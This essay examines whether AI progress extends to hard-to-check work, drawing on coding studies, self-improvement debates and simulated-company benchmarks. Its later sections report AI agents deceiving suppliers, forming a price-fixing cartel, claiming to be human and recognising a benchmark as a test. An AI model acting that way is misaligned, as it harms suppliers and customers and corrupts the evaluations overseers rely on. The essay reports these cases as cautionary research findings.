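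Programming gives a different warning. In a 2026 study that MIT Sloan described in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Suppose writing code takes a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast and nothing else faster. The time per release falls from 1 to

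(1 − s) + s/2.8

Releases rise by 30% if this equals 1/1.3, which gives s ≈ 0.36. The two figures are consistent if writing code was about a third of the job and the rest, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, went no faster. But this doesn't show that models are bad at the rest, because people may not have given them those tasks, and a company may have no reason to release more often.

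### One curve or two?

The strongest claim that progress is general comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It calls a stall in progress unlikely because every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Toby Ord suggested that tasks without a reliable check may instead follow a lower curve.

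Anthropic's main evidence comes from its own staff's work with Claude. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the tasks the company rated most open-ended, up from 26% six months earlier. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026. The company also examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models to propose the next step. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a better answer than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

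With 129 cases, each of those percentages has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement is probably real. But the tasks were all in software and AI research. A Claude model also judged the success rates and the next steps, and Anthropic picked moments when it knew the person had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

Much of the work that Anthropic calls open-ended is easy to check afterwards. In its main example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs and nobody knew why. Claude tried one setting after another, found the one responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The engineer's request was vague, but it was easy to check whether the jobs still crashed. A task like this, with unclear instructions but a clear result, is much more like fixing a bug than advising a client.

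The two positions are also closer than they sound, because "the same curve" can refer to a rate of growth or to a level. Two skills can double at the same pace while one stays at two-thirds of the other, and early data may not show that one will level off at 60% and the other at 90%. A lower curve could also mean that uncheckable work will reach the same level a year or two later. Anthropic's figures are good evidence against slow growth in software work, but they can't rule out a delay or a lower ceiling in other kinds of work.

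Yin and colleagues come closest to a controlled test. With automatic checks as the only reward, their model levelled off lower on conversation, as Ord's suggestion would predict. With a reward model, it went much higher, so at least part of the lower curve came from the choice of reward rather than the nature of the task. But using a reward model depends on having judges who can recognise good work. METR's staff judged tests of AI that models had designed and found none useful, which fits Ord's view better than Anthropic's.

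Anthropic concedes that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue, and that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more computation and data.

### Improving the learner instead

A model could also become good at uncheckable work by inventing a better way to learn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that this is likely to happen soon. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

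Patel notes how quickly AI came to dominate well-defined mathematics, and argues that trying enormous numbers of ideas and keeping those that raise a score would be worth more in AI research than in mathematics. He says AI companies mostly want a training method that works, even if nobody understands why, while solving many problems is only part of the job for mathematicians, who mostly want to understand.

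The argument depends on scores that can serve as proxies for general ability. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests several: how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text from 1700 or earlier could work out general relativity. Patel adds that learning methods tend to be useful beyond their original purpose. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and later used it to generate text and images.

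Patel agrees that current models are narrow, remarking that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He expects progress in AI research to produce a successor that learns video editing as easily as a person does. This route does not depend on much direct transfer from checkable tasks to other work.

AI is already speeding up checkable research. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same program for training a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the tests. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Patel also cites METR, which concluded after three months inside Anthropic that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

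Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, objects that raising a score is the easy part of building general AI, and that most of the work is turning vague aims into measures a model can't game. An experiment at Anthropic supports this. Researchers gave a team of Claude agents a score to improve on an open problem in AI safety, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two people working for a week closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, and the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

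*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists "Assuming AI research is just hill-climbing" first among 14 common mistakes. Choosing which problem to work on is a different skill from making incremental progress on a given one, and the mathematical results of 2026 provide little evidence that AI has it, since people had posed the problems. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ord thinks that AI improving itself probably won't set off an explosion of progress, but that the possibility is credible enough to justify preparing now.

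A better learner also still needs something to learn from. Patel answers that machine learning researchers can improve the data without being experts in anything else. In a study he helped to fund, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did, and the data improved mainly through filtering text and generating new text. His answer is reasonable for pretraining, where the text already exists, but filtering can't supply a record that nobody made, such as how a company's customers would have reacted to a different price. A model that learns from a hundred examples instead of a million would need far fewer such records, but it would still have to wait for the real events that produce them.

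The slower forecasts mostly rest on a different doubt, about whether there will be a software-only explosion, in which AI keeps finding more efficient methods while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. In late November, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil puts the chance of such an explosion within three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

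They disagree about whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Ten doublings would take about 27 months if each took 20% less time than the one before, or about 13 years if each took 20% more. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to put much confidence in the fast case, and his median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

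Even so, Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest shop for computer games, by the end of 2027. If models do this without practising the games, it will be better evidence of general skill than most experiments so far, because Steam sells many thousands of games, too many for any developer to build a training environment for each.

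## Can reinforcement learning train an AI to run a company?

A model cannot practise by running the same company repeatedly, as it can by replaying a Steam game. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel thinks current methods offer no environment that could make an AI as good as Elon Musk at building a space launch business, because the attempt has to take place in the real world and may last for years.

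This is a strong argument against training on the final results of whole companies. But many decisions inside a company have smaller results that arrive sooner, and researchers have built simulated companies that a computer can restart.

### Which parts of the job give a usable reward?

| Part of the job | Possible reward | Delay | What the reward misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The price and terms agreed | Hours to weeks | Whether the other side will deal with the company again |
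| Allocating money | The return on each project | Weeks for an advertisement, years for a factory | What the money would have earned elsewhere |
| Hiring | How well the person works and how long they stay | Months to years | How the rejected candidates would have done |
| Setting goals | Progress towards some further goal | Years | Whether a different goal would have been better |
| Answering for results | Whether the explanation matches the accounts | Days | Whether anyone bears the consequences |

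Negotiation comes closest to what reinforcement learning needs. Two models can bargain thousands of times in a simulation where the developer gives each a secret limit. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $70 gives the buyer $30 of the $40 between their limits, for a reward of 0.75. In a real negotiation nobody knows both limits, so the developer couldn't calculate this reward.

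Training an AI to allocate money ranges from easy to nearly impossible, depending on the type of spending. A company that buys advertisements every day gets thousands of results a year, but it may build only one factory in a decade. Hiring produces more results than building factories, but the company sees results only for the people it hired.

Setting goals is the hardest part of running a company to train with rewards, because a reward already assumes a goal. A developer who rewards a model for the share price in five years has already chosen the share price as the goal. The model could still learn which smaller goals help raise the share price, but it would get only one result from each five-year plan.

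A model could also learn to write accurate reports to a board, since a program can check the figures against the accounts and a rubric can be used to grade the rest. Responsibility, however, isn't a skill that practice improves. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI, the employees legally work for the start-up that set up the shop. When the AI cancels a shift, people at the start-up sort out the pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

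Chief executives mostly delegate the decisions that produce frequent results and make the rare ones themselves. Reinforcement learning is therefore better suited to the work of a buyer or an advertising manager than to that of a chief executive.

### How do executives learn from so few results?

Human executives get no more final results than a model would. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when people can trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had long studied errors of judgment and Klein had studied the skill of people such as firefighters, but they agreed on two conditions. There must be stable connections between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political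 forecasts generally don't, however confident they feel.

Kahneman and Klein also point out that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. An executive sees people's reactions in hundreds of meetings a year and could well become good at reading them, but may buy only three companies in a career, which gives little chance to learn from the results.

An AI can learn little from such rare decisions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a good executive gets 60% of major decisions right, and one with no skill gets 50%. After n decisions, the standard error of the success rate is about 0.5/√n, so it takes 100 decisions for the 10-point difference to equal two standard errors, or 25 years at four decisions a year. And if 1,000 executives with no skill each make five decisions, about 31 of them will get all five right by luck and appear skilled.

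Executives therefore probably learn most of what they know in other ways. Many first run a shop or a sales team, where results come faster, and they learn from colleagues and from the history of other companies. Boards also dismiss some who do badly, which may improve the average executive even if no individual learns from it. The human example therefore doesn't show that anyone can learn to run a company from its final results alone. A language model has been trained on much of the same history, and it could practise the junior jobs.

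Kahneman and Klein add that a simple formula can do better than an expert when outcomes are only weakly predictable, because it applies weak clues consistently. Tests of language models in simulated companies give a similar result.

### Simulated companies

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company for 500 days. The model starts with $1 million and no customers, and has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertisements, paying for research and negotiating with large customers. It can search the company's records, but it can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. Costs are immediate, but the revenue they bring may take weeks to arrive. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect. The score is the cash left at the end, and the simulation stops if cash falls below zero.

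Each of 16 models had three tries, and only three models finished any try with more money than they started with. In their best tries, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two tries. A simple program with no language model made $15.8 million by keeping prices fixed, concentrating on a few groups of customers, and adjusting capacity to recent use.

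The models' scores have changed a lot between versions of the paper. In June, The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported $47.15 million for Claude Fable 5, $27.8 million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, all above the same simple program's $15.8 million. In the revised paper, GPT-5.5's best completed run ended with $33,260. Chen and colleagues also found that changing the software that connects a model to the simulator greatly changed the results. The comparison with the simple program is therefore fragile. The paper also predates GPT-6 Astra.

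The length of the simulation doesn't explain all the failures. When the researchers shortened it to 50 days, no model they tested finished with more than its starting cash. But a new company may need longer than that to earn back what it spends on finding customers. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the competitors made the task much easier.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) tested whether models learn from experience within one simulated year. The model runs a start-up with $200,000, chooses contracts and assigns employees to them. About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients, who greatly increase the work after the model accepts. The only sign that a client is dishonest is that its projects keep failing. The model sees only its last 20 turns, so it has to write down anything it will need later.

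Five of 12 models made a profit on average. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with $1.27 million, and GLM-5 ended with $1.21 million at about an eleventh of the running cost. Half the models accepted contracts from dishonest clients more often than they would have by choosing at random. In two-thirds of the runs, the model's notes contained no list of clients to avoid. Failing to spot dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies.

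### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, studied this failure more closely. In their simulator, SMB Bench, a model is in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days. The wholesaler sells to walk-in customers and to six regular customers, such as restaurants.

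Two of the effects are easy to miss. When a shelf is empty, the sales records don't show what people would have bought, so demand looks lower than it is. In some of the simulated quarters, regular customers who receive too little also order less later. If deliveries fall 10% short for three weeks, a customer's orders shrink by two-thirds. The model can have a customer's shortages filled from a local market, but at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

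Over 859 simulated quarters, only three of 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule:

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| A solver that knows the future | $16,923 |
| A program that follows expert practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest of the 16 | −$8,667 |

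The models often wrote down the right diagnosis and then didn't act on it. In 136 cases, a model recorded its forecast of demand for a product, and in 107 of those it stocked less than 60% of that amount. After broccoli had run out seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned a modest increase. It kept ordering too little, and broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days.

The same thing happened with customers. Of the 323 quarters examined in which customers reacted to short deliveries, the model wrote in 69 that its own short deliveries were causing orders to fall. It protected all six customers within three days of writing this in only 12 of those 69. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but never protected all six customers in time.

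To check whether the models would have done better by acting on their own notes, Bansal and colleagues replayed some of the weeks after a shortage and placed the orders the models had called for. This raised the value of the business by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, a large gain for a wholesaler whose normal profit margin is about 3%. The test covered only two models, and they may have had reasons for holding back that they didn't write down. Still, the result is good evidence that the models had useful knowledge they weren't using.

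This failure should suit reinforcement learning better than ignorance would, provided that a model follows its own diagnosis now and then.

### Training on restored mornings

Bansal and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.8-27B, the open model that Microsoft had trained on office tasks. They first rewarded single decisions about restocking onions. The scores for those decisions rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell. All the products share cash, delivery fees and cold storage, so a decision that was good for onions alone could be bad for the business.

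They then rewarded the profit for the quarter, but started each attempt near the end. Because the simulator can restore any recorded morning exactly, they could branch from runs that stronger models had already completed. Each group in the training worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose a recorded run and a morning between day 60 and day 85.
2. The simulator replayed the run up to that morning.
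3. Qwen continued from there to the end of the quarter four times, with the same chance events each time.
4. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it finished properly and beat the recorded run's profit, and 0 otherwise.

The advantage was (reward − group mean) / group mean. If one of four continuations succeeded, its advantage was (1 − 0.25) / 0.25 = +3, and the three failures got −1 each.

In one group, the recorded run had lost $3,632. These were the four continuations:

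| Continuation | Ordered on the first three mornings | Profit for the quarter | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,364 kg | −$2,725 | +1 |
| Second | 956 kg | −$2,883 | +1 |
| Third, which withdrew protection from customers | 667 kg | −$3,725 | −1 |
| Fourth, which ran out of cash | 642 kg | −$3,737 | −1 |

The last two did only about $100 worse than the recorded run, yet got the full negative advantage. The researchers also tried a reward in dollars, which seems more precise, but it worked badly. It counted a run that broke down as a loss of $65,000. The method compares each continuation with the average of the others, so if one breaks down and the other three each lose $20,000, each of those three is $15,000 above its average and is strongly reinforced despite a poor result. The researchers suspect that this rewarded long-winded runs that had barely avoided breaking down. The share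 of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69% during training with dollar rewards, compared with 94% under the pass/fail reward.

The whole training run consisted of four updates with 16 continuations each. Only eight of the 16 groups contained both successes and failures and so gave a usable signal. The researchers then tested the policy on a business that they had kept out of both training and development, using the same instructions before and after training:

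| Measure over 12 test quarters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Quarters with a loss of more than $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Times it withdrew protection, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters in which it protected every customer from the first day | 10 | 12 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The gain in profit was $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133. The 95% range runs from a fall of about $700 to a rise of about $3,700, so the training may not have raised profit at all. If the average gain stayed the same, each version would need about 28 test quarters for the gain to reach two standard errors. The drop from three severe losses to one could also easily be chance.

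The change in behaviour is more convincing. After training, the model recognised the problem about as often as before but stuck to its decision to protect customers. One bad quarter may have exaggerated the difference, because the untrained model misread a single onion order and then withdrew protection 31 times in two days. If those 31 are included in its roughly 70 withdrawals, it still averaged about 3.5 withdrawals per quarter in the other 11 quarters, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

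The trained model was consistent, but its business wasn't profitable. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. An affordable wholesale offer had been available for about 90% of the trained model's emergency spending. The model protected its customers but didn't keep enough stock to do so cheaply. One likely cause was an instruction from the researchers that limited stock to what would sell before its price had to come down. The model held less than a day's stock, while deliveries took 1.3 days on average.

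Better instructions also seem to have helped more than training. On a separate business used for development, new instructions raised the untrained model's average from −$8,599 to +$1,216, partly because fewer runs broke down. Training added another $1,203, but that gain depended on how the researchers scored one failed run. Among completed quarters, the untrained model did slightly better than the trained one.

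### Why copying successful runs failed

Bansal and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on good examples, which seems simpler than reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3.6-35B, an earlier model, to imitate the 65,235 actions in the 44 most profitable runs on the training businesses. The model became much better at predicting the next token of runs it had not seen. But when it had to continue from day 60 itself, 17 of 24 runs broke down, and none beat the recorded profit.

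Most of the breakdowns were command formatting errors. The runs came from models that reason before they act, but their developers keep that reasoning private, so Qwen learned from the actions alone. It also copied those models' faster pace, which gave it more chances to make an error. GPT-6 Astra made about 26 calls a day, while Qwen3.8 normally made about seven. Over 1,000 calls, an error rate of one in 800 is enough to stop 71% of runs.

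The experiment doesn't rule out imitation. The seven completed runs made $1,284 ± $1,763 more than matched runs by the model before fine-tuning, so the true effect could be positive or negative. Training on recordings that include the reasoning might also work much better. The two results aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because the reinforcement learning used a newer model and different instructions.

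### AI-run shops

Anthropic began testing Claude as a shopkeeper in mid-2025 with Project Vend, which lasted several weeks, according to IntuitionLabs. Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claude lost money at first, gave steep discounts when employees pushed for them, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

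In December, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal tested an AI-run kiosk in the newspaper's offices, with a second AI as its chief executive. The AIs had $1,000 and spent some of it on a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Reporters also talked them into giving away the kiosk's stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and they tried harder to cheat the shop than simulated customers usually do.

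Andon Labs then gave $100,000 and a shop that rents for $7,500 a month to Luna, an AI based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop, Andon Market, opened on April 10, 2026, with two human employees. Luna hired them, found builders and wrote a staff handbook. It also ordered far too many candles, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April. In September, Slashdot linked to a local reporter's account, which said the shop had no customers and was still losing money.

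PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported that a Stockholm café run by an AI had strong business after two weeks, but the novelty may have drawn many of the customers.

With only one shop, researchers can't separate the manager's skill from the effects of location or luck. In a larger trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and no human help, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

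| Model | Sales | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

Astra came first by doing very little, spending an average of $65 per business on advertising and turning away paying customers because it applied a delivery-time rule too strictly. Fable's funeral programme business had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses ($338) and the largest loss ($503).

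If profit over 77 hours were the reward and these three averages were attempts in a GRPO group, Astra's would get an advantage of about +1.3 and Fable's about −0.3, so training would favour Astra, which sold nothing. Yet Fable's approach might have done better over a year, since a business can improve its advertisements only after it has run some. A longer trial would reward learning from earlier advertisements, but would also produce fewer results.

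### Does a poor score mean that the task can't be trained?

Scores on these simulated companies measure what models can do now. They are weak evidence of what models could do after thousands of attempts at the same task, since AlphaZero also played badly before its training.

Chen and colleagues tried many settings for the simple program in CEO-Bench's simulator and reported the best, while each language model had to learn how the market worked during its scored run. The program's higher score is partly evidence that practice in a simulator helps.

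SMB Bench's training experiment is more relevant, but it used only 64 continuations, while Microsoft's training on office tasks used 7,200 attempts. An uncertain gain after so little training doesn't show whether a longer run would succeed. The test was also narrow, covering 12 quarters at one simulated wholesaler.

Scores on one simulated business have also risen quickly. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 to run a simulated vending machine for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515. The AI companies haven't said whether they train on similar simulations, so the improvement could come from that training or from general ability.

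Newer models don't always do better. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th on the vending-machine benchmark in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It treated the task as a likely test, recalled details from the benchmark's paper, and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its low rank may therefore reflect its behavior in tests as much as its business skill.

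### What better simulators could and couldn't fix

A good simulator would make it possible to replay a company from the same starting point, and some of the data for building one already exists. Bansal and colleagues based their simulated shoppers on a public set of retail records and the prices on government reports, and checked the workflow with people in the trade. AI can also write more of the simulator's software, as it now does for copies of websites.

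Long simulations still take a lot of compute. A model uses 60 to 100 million tokens per simulated year in Vending-Bench 2. At 80 million tokens per attempt, training with as many attempts as R1-Zero made would take about 420 trillion tokens, 29 times as many as R1-Zero's base model was trained on. Starting attempts late in the year, as in the SMB Bench training, uses fewer tokens but gives the model no practice at early decisions.

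A harder problem is that real records don't show how a restaurant would have reacted if its supplier had behaved differently, so someone has to write a rule for that. In SMB Bench, short deliveries can quickly drive restaurants away, and the trained policy learned to keep them as customers at almost any price. In quarters where customers didn't react, that habit was costly, and the policy lost an average of $3,557 while GPT-6 Astra made $5,218. If real restaurants are more forgiving than the simulated ones, the same thing would happen in a real business.

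Developers could vary the simulator's rules between attempts, as they vary friction when training robots, so that the policy has to find out what kind of customers it has. Real experiments could narrow the range of rules to simulate. A shop can offer different prices to different customers to estimate what would have happened at another price, but it can't test a merger this way. Markets also change, so a simulator that matches last year's customers may be wrong about next year's. Simulation is more reliable for training robots because the laws of physics stay the same.

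A company's rivals respond to what it does. Self-play could simulate these rivals, but companies, unlike opponents in Go, can all gain at once by raising prices together. In a version of Vending-Bench with several machines at one location, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and raised the price of bottled water to $3, Futurism reports. Policies that train against each other for profit could learn to fix prices routinely.

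A reward based only on money would encourage other misconduct too. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A simulated supplier won't sue or warn other suppliers unless the developer programs it to. The developer can add penalties for known kinds of fraud, but the model may find others.

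Training on real businesses would avoid a simulator's errors, and small businesses aren't prohibitively expensive. The 15 online businesses lost an average of $183 each. At that rate, 7,200 businesses would lose about $1.3 million, excluding computing costs. An AI company could easily afford that. But thousands of new shops would compete for the same advertising space and customers, so each shop would affect the others' results.
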